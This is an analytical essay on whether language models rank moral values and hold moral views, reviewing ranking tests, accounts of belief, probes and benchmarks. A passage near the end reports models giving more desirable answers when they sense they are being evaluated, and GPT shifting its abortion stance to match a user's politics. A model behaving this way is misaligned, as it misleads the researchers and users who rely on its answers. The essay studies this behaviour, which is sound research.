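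### Testing for a ranking before fitting one

A Thurstonian model always produces a ranking, even from choices that contain none, although it then fits poorly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, first tested whether a ranking existed. They used seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In each question, a language model chose the worse of two wrongs that violated different principles.

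Wasson and colleagues wrote out all 21 possible pairs of seven principles at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token instead of sampling answers. In every model, these two tokens accounted for at least 98% of the probability on average, so this method was less risky here than with models that tend to open with a disclaimer.

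They then applied three tests to each of the 60 sets.

| Test | What the probabilities must allow | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | One ranking that the model follows at least half the time in every pair | 36 |
| High certainty model | One ranking that the model follows at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 |
| General random utility model | A mixture of rankings, with the model drawing one at random for each answer | 13 |

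GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that passed the strictest version of the single-ranking test. DeepSeek passed the weak version in nine of its 12 sets and the strict version in none, so its answers usually fit a single ranking, but only loosely.

A pass rate of 36 out of 60 is far higher than coin flips would produce. There are 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or about 0.24%, form a ranking. The models' choices therefore had a good deal of structure, even when they did not form a full ranking.

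The result can also be reconciled with *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues report cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. A low rate of cycles can still produce many failed sets, because each set in the later study contains 35 triples and fails if any of them forms a cycle. If every triple had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of the sets would fail. At 2%, about half would. The observed failure rate was 40%. This comparison is rough, because the triples are not independent and the studies used different models and questions.

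Seror (2024) reached a more favourable result in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, which covers nearly 40 models and five areas of morality. Seror used methods that economists developed to check whether a person's purchases could come from one stable set of preferences. At least one model from each major provider behaved approximately as if it were maximising a single utility function. This standard tolerates some inconsistency, whereas in Wasson's tests a set fails if it contains a single cycle. Many of the other models may also have done worse.

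Passing a test for a ranking is not enough to show that the ranking is moral. Suppose a researcher always lists the principles in the same order, with physical care before fairness and fairness before loyalty. A model that answers "1" every time will produce a perfect ranking from physical care to loyalty. If the researcher swaps the two situations in every pair, the same answers will produce the reverse ranking.

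Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the situations changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes may be minor, because two neighbouring principles trading places would count, but others were larger. At one level of severity, physical care dropped from first to sixth in Grok's ranking, and the correlation between the rankings before and after the swap was −0.86. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with no change in three of its six cases.

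### How averaging can produce a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now had a ranking, and all four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets.

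An invented example with three values shows how this can happen. Each percentage is the probability that the model favours the first value over the second.

| Set | Care over fairness | Fairness over loyalty | Care over loyalty | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 90% | Care, loyalty, fairness |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 90% | Fairness, care, loyalty |
| Average of 1 and 2 | 65% | 65% | 90% | Care, fairness, loyalty |
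| 3 | 90% | 90% | 40% | None |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 90% | None |
| Average of 3 and 4 | 65% | 65% | 65% | Care, fairness, loyalty |

In set 1, the model slightly favours loyalty over fairness, and in set 2 it slightly favours fairness over care. A strong opposite preference in the other set outweighs each of these, so the average has an order that neither set has. Sets 3 and 4 are more extreme, because their average has a ranking even though neither set does. In set 3, care beats fairness, fairness beats loyalty, and loyalty beats care. Set 4 has the reverse cycle.

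Averaging also makes the test for a mixture of rankings easier to pass. With three options, the probabilities must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for every ordering of the options. Set 3 fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4. The average of sets 3 and 4 passes easily, since 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.65 = 0.65. Averages of conflicting answers move towards 50%, and a model at exactly 50% on every pair would always pass. Four of the five models passed this test after averaging, compared with 13 of the 60 separate sets, and some of that improvement is simply arithmetic.

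Wasson and colleagues may go too far in calling the averaged ranking an artefact, because averaging can also recover a real ranking from noisy answers. Sets 1 and 2 are each one swap away from "care, fairness, loyalty". If that were the model's real order and each set contained one small error, the average would be right even though both sets were wrong. Seven principles also have 5,040 possible rankings, so an exact match is a lot to require. A better test would be whether the averaged ranking predicts the model's choices in new cases.

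The study also averaged over both the order of the situations and their severity. Order has no moral relevance, so averaging it out is as reasonable here as in *Utility Engineering*. But the severity levels contain different wrongs, and a model could sensibly rank the principles differently for serious and trivial cases. Averaging only the two orders within each level would show how much of the instability comes from order and how much from the cases.

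Even a stable ranking of these wrongs would not show that a model ranks care above loyalty. At every level of severity, human raters had judged violations of physical care to be worse than violations of loyalty. A model that ranked the wrongs only by seriousness, regardless of the principle each one violated, could therefore put physical care first and loyalty last.

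## When a model can be said to hold a moral view

A language model that always ranks care above loyalty might be following a moral view, a sense of which wrongs are more serious, or a habit of answering. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what it would take for a model to hold a moral view. Suppose the view is that an old man's safety matters more than a promise not to tell his daughter he fell. The claim that a model holds this view can mean at least four things, and each is affected differently if the model's answer changes between forced-choice and open-ended questions.

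| What "the model holds this view" could mean | What a flip between formats would imply |
|---|---|
| The model tends to answer, advise and act as a person with the view would | Part of the pattern is missing |
| The view belongs to the best overall explanation of what the model does | Another explanation, such as a preference for the word "no", may predict some answers better |
| A state inside the model represents the view and guides its output | The state changed with the format, or the format distorted the answer |
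| The model tends to support this side in one kind of use | Nothing, unless the format varies within that use |

### A pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that believing something is nothing more than being disposed to do and experience the things we associate with that belief. In his example, a person who believes there is beer in the fridge will usually say so when asked, look in the fridge when she wants a beer, and feel surprised if the beer is gone. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them she has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she has the belief.

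For the neighbour's fall, the pattern might include advising the user to tell the daughter, warning a user who plans to keep quiet, and giving safety the same priority when a friend wants to hide his epilepsy from his employer. A single multiple-choice answer tests only a small part of this pattern.

Some gaps in the pattern don't count against the belief. Joe may know there is beer in his fridge but deny it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel excuses this because the failure is confined to a narrow range of circumstances. A model's hedging might be excusable in the same way if it results from a developer's rule against volunteering opinions. A tendency to answer "no" might also be excusable if the model gives the same advice on a rating scale and in its own words. The excuse is weaker if the model's job is to answer yes/no questions, for instance as a content filter, because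 the failure then occurs in the circumstances that matter most.

Other cases are neither clear belief nor clear disbelief. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies to a friend that her son smokes marijuana but is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, rather than 60% confident throughout. A model that gives firm but contradictory advice under different wordings is more like Geraldine than like someone who is undecided. On this account, once a researcher has described which answers the model gives in which situations, there is no further fact about what it believes.

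The account also makes some differences between formats less surprising. Schwitzgebel points out that people can often answer "P? Yes or no?" correctly but fail to come up with P when the question is open-ended, as he does with the surnames of his college acquaintances. A person who recognises a name but can't recall it still knows something, so a mismatch between forced-choice and open-ended answers doesn't show that a model has no view.

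Part of the account is hard to apply to models because the pattern includes conscious experiences, such as surprise, and nobody knows whether models have any. Schwitzgebel discusses imaginary creatures that have beliefs about the weather but can't act on them, and says that without the matching experiences and thoughts there would be no reason to call them believers. A model might instead have much of the behaviour and none of the experience. He leaves how closely something must match the pattern to judgment and context, so the account does not settle whether such a model would count as a believer.

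Some philosophers also doubt that moral views are beliefs, and think they are closer to approval or desire. This matters little here, because *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) extends the account to attitudes in general, including desire, resentment and love. The account also covers people whose words and actions conflict. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but acts as if they were not. He thinks it would be wrong to say simply that this person has the belief, or to say that the person lacks it. The same would be true of a model that puts truthfulness first in the abstract but chooses to deceive in particular cases.

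### The best explanation of the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. In his view, if these predictions succeed reliably across a great deal of behaviour, the system is a believer in the full sense. Whether a model holds a moral view then depends on whether attributing that view to it accounts for its behaviour better than other explanations do.

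The table shows four answers from an invented model and two explanations of them.

| Request | Answer | "It puts safety first" | "It prefers the word no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I tell his daughter? Yes or no. | "No" | Predicts the opposite | Predicts the answer |
| Should I keep the promise? Yes or no. | "No" | Predicts the answer | Predicts the answer |
| Decide in your own words. | "Tell her" | Predicts the answer | Predicts nothing |
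| Decide in your own words about a friend who hides his epilepsy. | "Tell his employer" | Predicts the answer | Predicts nothing |

The two explanations cover all four answers only when combined. The model gives priority to safety, but a strong tendency to answer "no" can override that priority in yes/no questions. Huang's formula for yes/no bias likewise adds the effect of the question's form to a separately measured stance.

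By adding enough other influences to an explanation, a researcher could reconcile almost any set of answers with almost any moral view. Each added influence therefore has to improve predictions about new cases, a requirement that Huang's formula only partly met.

Predicting a model's choices within a single format is also not enough to show that it holds a moral view. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the utilities predicted new choices well, but promising a model an outcome it preferred did not improve its work.

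### A state inside the model

Schwitzgebel's account identifies a belief with a surface pattern of dispositions. Other accounts identify it with whatever causes that pattern (Moore, 2023, *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*). If a moral view is an internal cause of this kind, a model could hold one that its answers express badly.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs inside the model because they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable ones. An economist can learn how likely a person thinks an event is by paying her for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. However, researchers with a model's files can read and change the numbers it computes at every step. They have no comparable access to a brain.

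One tool is a probe, a small program that reads some of a model's internal numbers and predicts whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that the internal state behind these predictions should meet. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | What it would involve for a moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state matches the truth on questions with known answers | Contested moral questions have no agreed answers to check against |
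| Coherence | Rephrasing a sentence leaves the reading unchanged, and negating it reverses the reading | The rephrased sentence must have the same moral meaning |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | A method developed on geography would have to work on promises |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Changing the state should change the model's advice |

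A probe's accuracy alone can mislead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

Coherence does not solve this problem, because many properties other than truth are coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of being believed by most Westerners. With moral views, such properties would be even harder to tell apart. A state that marks what most people approve of and a state that marks what the model itself favours would look the same on a clear case such as cruelty to animals. They would differ on contested cases, where a researcher has no known answers to check the probe against.

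The condition of use is a better test of whether a model holds a moral view. If researchers alter the state and the model stops advising people to put safety first, the state influenced its advice. But a model could base its advice on a prediction of what people would approve of. The experiment can't show whether that amounts to a moral view, because that is a philosophical question.

Measuring a model's internal state could help explain why its answer flips. If the state stays the same, the format has distorted the answer. If the state flips too, it fails the coherence condition and is a poor candidate for a settled view. Huang recorded only answers, so the results fit either possibility.

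Part of the case for examining models' internal states has weakened since 2024. Herrmann and Levinstein argued that models provided little behaviour to study, partly because they did not plan over long periods. Models now also work as agents, and researchers can study much more behaviour through records of their actions. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of most commercial models, so they have to rely on behaviour anyway.

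### A tendency in one kind of use

Röttger and colleagues avoid the question of belief by recommending local claims, which describe a model's answers in a specified setting. An example is "This model usually supports disclosure when users ask for advice about an elderly relative," whereas "This model values safety over promises" is a global claim.

Röttger and colleagues have a theoretical reason for their recommendation as well as an experimental one. They cite Shanahan and colleagues, who describe chat systems as role-players that can produce many characters, so there may be no single speaker whose opinions a questionnaire could record. But Röttger and colleagues add that training on human preferences gives a model default positions, and that it makes sense to ask what these are. In their experiments, the models took the same side on some political statements however the researchers asked,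 and on others seemed to draw from a range of opinions. They expect later models to be more stable, but warn that no finite set of answers can guarantee what a model will do next.

A local claim is useful even without a theory of belief. An editor who wants help with articles about tax needs to know how the model writes about tax, whether or not it believes what it writes. It is hard to decide how narrow the setting should be. If each wording counts as a separate setting, a true claim about one prompt doesn't predict how the model will respond to a user who words the request differently. A useful local claim has to hold across the different ways people phrase the same kind of request, which is why Röttger and colleagues also ask for extensive robustness tests.

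Huang gives a reason to go further than local claims. If a model's ratings agree across separate requests when the scale, its direction and the wording change, Huang argues, the agreement must come from a stable disposition. The agreement was considerable, with differences between dilemmas, rather than between forms of the question, accounting for 79% to 97% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Reasoning also had little effect on some models' stances. Claude Opus 5's stance moved by only 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1, between no reasoning and maximum reasoning.

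This is a strong argument against the idea that the format creates the stance from nothing, but it doesn't show that the stance is a general moral view. Huang used the same story text in every form of a question, so a model could have learned a standard verdict on a well-known story. Huang accepts that the results concern changes of form rather than content, and that a coherent stance does not establish moral competence.

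The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Huang shows that a researcher can separate a model's stance on a particular dilemma from the effect of the question's form. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to treating such a result as a value that the model will express everywhere. A stance measured on 18 dilemmas could be real and still be of little help in predicting how the model will answer the neighbour.

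### Reasons as well as verdicts

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). They argue that current tests do not prove competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works.

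The paper gives three reasons. Models have seen much of the existing test material, and the published commentary on it, during training. Their answers can change with small changes in the form of the question. Moral norms also vary between subjects and cultures, which no test can resolve. To address the first problem, the paper suggests new cases that models can't have seen in training, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

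For the second, the researchers propose varying both relevant and irrelevant details. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should take the party into account but ignore whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Format effects are failures to ignore irrelevant details, because the letter attached to an option is no more relevant than the day of the week. A model that ignored every irrelevant detail could still lack competence if it also ignored relevant ones.

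*Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models and found that researchers had mostly measured performance. All but one of the papers tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid online workers. Only three examined whether a model could tell that it needed more information, although recognizing this may be the best response to an incomplete case.

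Snoswell and colleagues object to such reference standards because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They propose judging a model as we judge other people in a society with many moral outlooks. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Under this standard, two models could disagree about the neighbour's fall and both be reasonable. A model whose verdict changed whenever the options were swapped would not be treating similar cases alike.

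*MoReBench* (2025) is designed to grade the reasoning itself. For 1,000 moral scenarios, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 to +3. In the neighbour's case, a response might earn three points for recognising that another fall could kill him and two for suggesting that the user ask to be released from the promise, and lose three for advising the user to threaten him. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets. The researchers graded both the final answers and the reasoning that models write before answering, although some companies release only a summary of that reasoning.

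The researchers also checked whether the criteria favoured one side. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote a strong argument for one conclusion and another group wrote one for the opposite conclusion. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, were not significantly different. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small preference, but the result suggests that a good argument can score well whichever side it takes.

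*MoReBench* reports that a model's size and its results on mathematics, coding and science tests do not predict how well it reasons about morality. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines the benchmark and attributes part of the sceptical result to the wording and coverage of the scoring criteria. It finds that current models can identify the moral considerations in a structured dilemma and weigh them reasonably. Fixed criteria can miss a good reason, just as a forced-choice question can omit the answer a model would have given.

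A good justification may also have nothing to do with the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues report that 33 of the 69 papers asked models for justifications, but none tested whether these had produced the verdicts. A researcher can test this by changing a fact the model cites. If the model advises telling the daughter because her father has already fallen twice, the researcher can remove the earlier falls and ask again. A model that gives the same advice with a new justification may have had several good reasons. But if it gives the same advice however many of those reasons the researcher removes, its justifications probably don't produce the advice.

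Chandak and colleagues came close to such a test. They changed the patient's wishes in their medical dilemmas, and the models' answers changed too. This is better evidence that a model responds to reasons than a well-written paragraph from the model, because it does not depend on the model's account of itself.

### People are unstable too

Sensitivity to the form of a question is a poor reason to deny that a model has moral views if people with firm moral views are sensitive to it too. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers, who have more reason than most people to hold settled opinions about famous moral cases. The order in which the philosophers read versions of cases such as the trolley problem affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. It also influenced which general principles they accepted afterwards. In a later experiment,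 neither expertise on the topic nor encouragement to reflect reduced these effects.

If the philosophers nevertheless hold views about these cases, then a model's sensitivity to order isn't enough to show that it has none. The philosophers' views may instead be less settled than they thought, which would put them in the same in-between position as Geraldine. Either way, a researcher who excuses the philosophers can't treat the same kind of effect as decisive against a model.

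How often a model's answers flip still matters, because occasional flips leave more of a pattern intact than frequent ones. Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral choices also reverse when framing and order change. But Röttger and colleagues consider models far more sensitive than people, and Cheung and colleagues found a bias towards answering "no" in most of the models they tested but not in the people in their experiments.

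We have much more evidence about a philosopher than her answers to two trolley questions. She may have defended a principle in print, changed her diet because of it, and kept to it when doing so required a sacrifice. This evidence can support the claim that she holds a moral view even when her answers about particular cases are inconsistent. But a study of a model often offers no evidence beyond the model's answers to a questionnaire.

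People who notice that they have contradicted themselves can also decide which judgment to give up and remember the decision. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. Separate requests therefore reveal a contradiction without giving the model a chance to resolve it. A fairer comparison with people would be to show the model both of its answers, ask which one it stands by, and check whether it applies that answer to further cases in the same conversation.

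### When the test looks like a test

People tend to give flattering answers about themselves when they know someone is assessing them, which researchers call social desirability bias. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues reported a similar bias in language models. When the models could infer from a personality questionnaire that they were being evaluated, their answers moved towards the more desirable end of each trait. That study tested models that are now old, and it measured personality rather than moral views. In Törnberg and Schimmel's more recent study of political questions, models also usually guessed that someone like a researcher or pollster was asking, but the experiment left open whether this changed their answers.

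Haas and colleagues also want questions that prevent models from predicting the answer people hope to hear. This is difficult with moral questions because developers train models on human approval. A model that holds honesty as a value and one that only predicts what people like to hear will both praise honesty in a questionnaire. To tell them apart, a researcher needs cases where the approved answer changes but the moral question stays the same. In Timoneda's conversations, GPT changed its position on abortion to match the user's politics, as a model that only predicts what people like to hear would.

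Wording a test as a request for help can also make it less obvious. "My neighbour made me promise not to tell his daughter about his fall" looks like an ordinary message from a user, whereas a list of statements to rate on a four-point agreement scale looks like a test. If a model supports disclosure on the questionnaire but routinely helps users conceal such falls, its questionnaire answers do not show how it responds to requests for help. If its answers match the help it gives, social desirability becomes a less likely explanation for them, though the model might still recognise that the user is invented.

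### Four tests of a reported view

Four tests help grade the strength of the evidence that a model holds a moral view. Each rules out an explanation that the others may not.

| Test | How to check it for the neighbour's fall | What a pass makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer across forms | Swap the options, labels and equivalent wordings | A pull towards a word, letter or position |
| Agreement between independent methods | Compare balanced choices, ratings and free-text verdicts | A habit peculiar to one kind of question |
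| Prediction of behaviour | Use the recorded stance to predict the advice users get, or what an agent does with the information | A stance that appears only in tests |
| Response to reasons | Change how dangerous the fall was, then change only the day on which it happened | A fixed verdict that ignores the case |

A model can fail an earlier test and still pass a later one. For example, it could respond well to reasons in its own words but fail the first test because it tends to answer "no". A model that always recommended disclosure would pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. A model doesn't have to pass perfectly, since people would not. Its results should be compared with how often its answers change when a researcher repeats the same question.

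The claim that GPT-5.2 puts care first among moral values has to be narrowed to physical harm before any test can support it. Wasson and colleagues had the model repeatedly choose the worse of two wrongs, and they treated physical and emotional care as separate principles. In the model's averaged ranking, violations of physical care came first, but violations of emotional care came only fifth out of seven, behind sanctity, liberty and fairness.

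The evidence on the first test is mixed. Even GPT-5.2, the most stable of the five models, gave different results half the time when the two situations swapped places. Across all five models, physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets of choices that formed a ranking, but last in four, all with the situations in reversed order. The study did not reword the questions or offer a neutral answer, so it applied only part of this test.

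The study used only one method, so it can't show that different methods agree. Wasson and colleagues note that the averaged rankings fit earlier findings that models favour care and fairness. The rankings also fit a human study in which most people judged violations of physical care the worst and violations of loyalty the least bad. This agreement with people is encouraging, but a model that had only learned which answer people usually give would show it too. Wasson and colleagues cite other research in which models' self-reported values did not predict their later judgments, so a second method might not give the same ranking.

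The study did not test behaviour outside these choices. To do that, a researcher could have GPT-5.2 manage a work schedule in which keeping a promise to a colleague would leave another worker in an unsafe place. If the ranking holds in practice, the model should usually protect the worker without being asked to compare care with loyalty.

Wasson and colleagues compared wrongs from the same band of severity. For the fourth test, a researcher could use the same material to pair a minor physical injury with a grave betrayal. A model that weighs the two values should sometimes judge the betrayal worse. A model that always judged the injury worse would have a perfectly stable ranking, but it might only be responding to the mention of physical harm.

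The present evidence supports the much narrower claim that GPT-5.2 tends, on average, to pick physical harm as worse than disloyalty when it has to choose between two short descriptions by number and without reasoning. This is a local claim in Röttger's sense, and the tendency is a small part of the pattern that Schwitzgebel describes. The neighbour's friend could not infer from it whether GPT-5.2 would advise breaking the promise.
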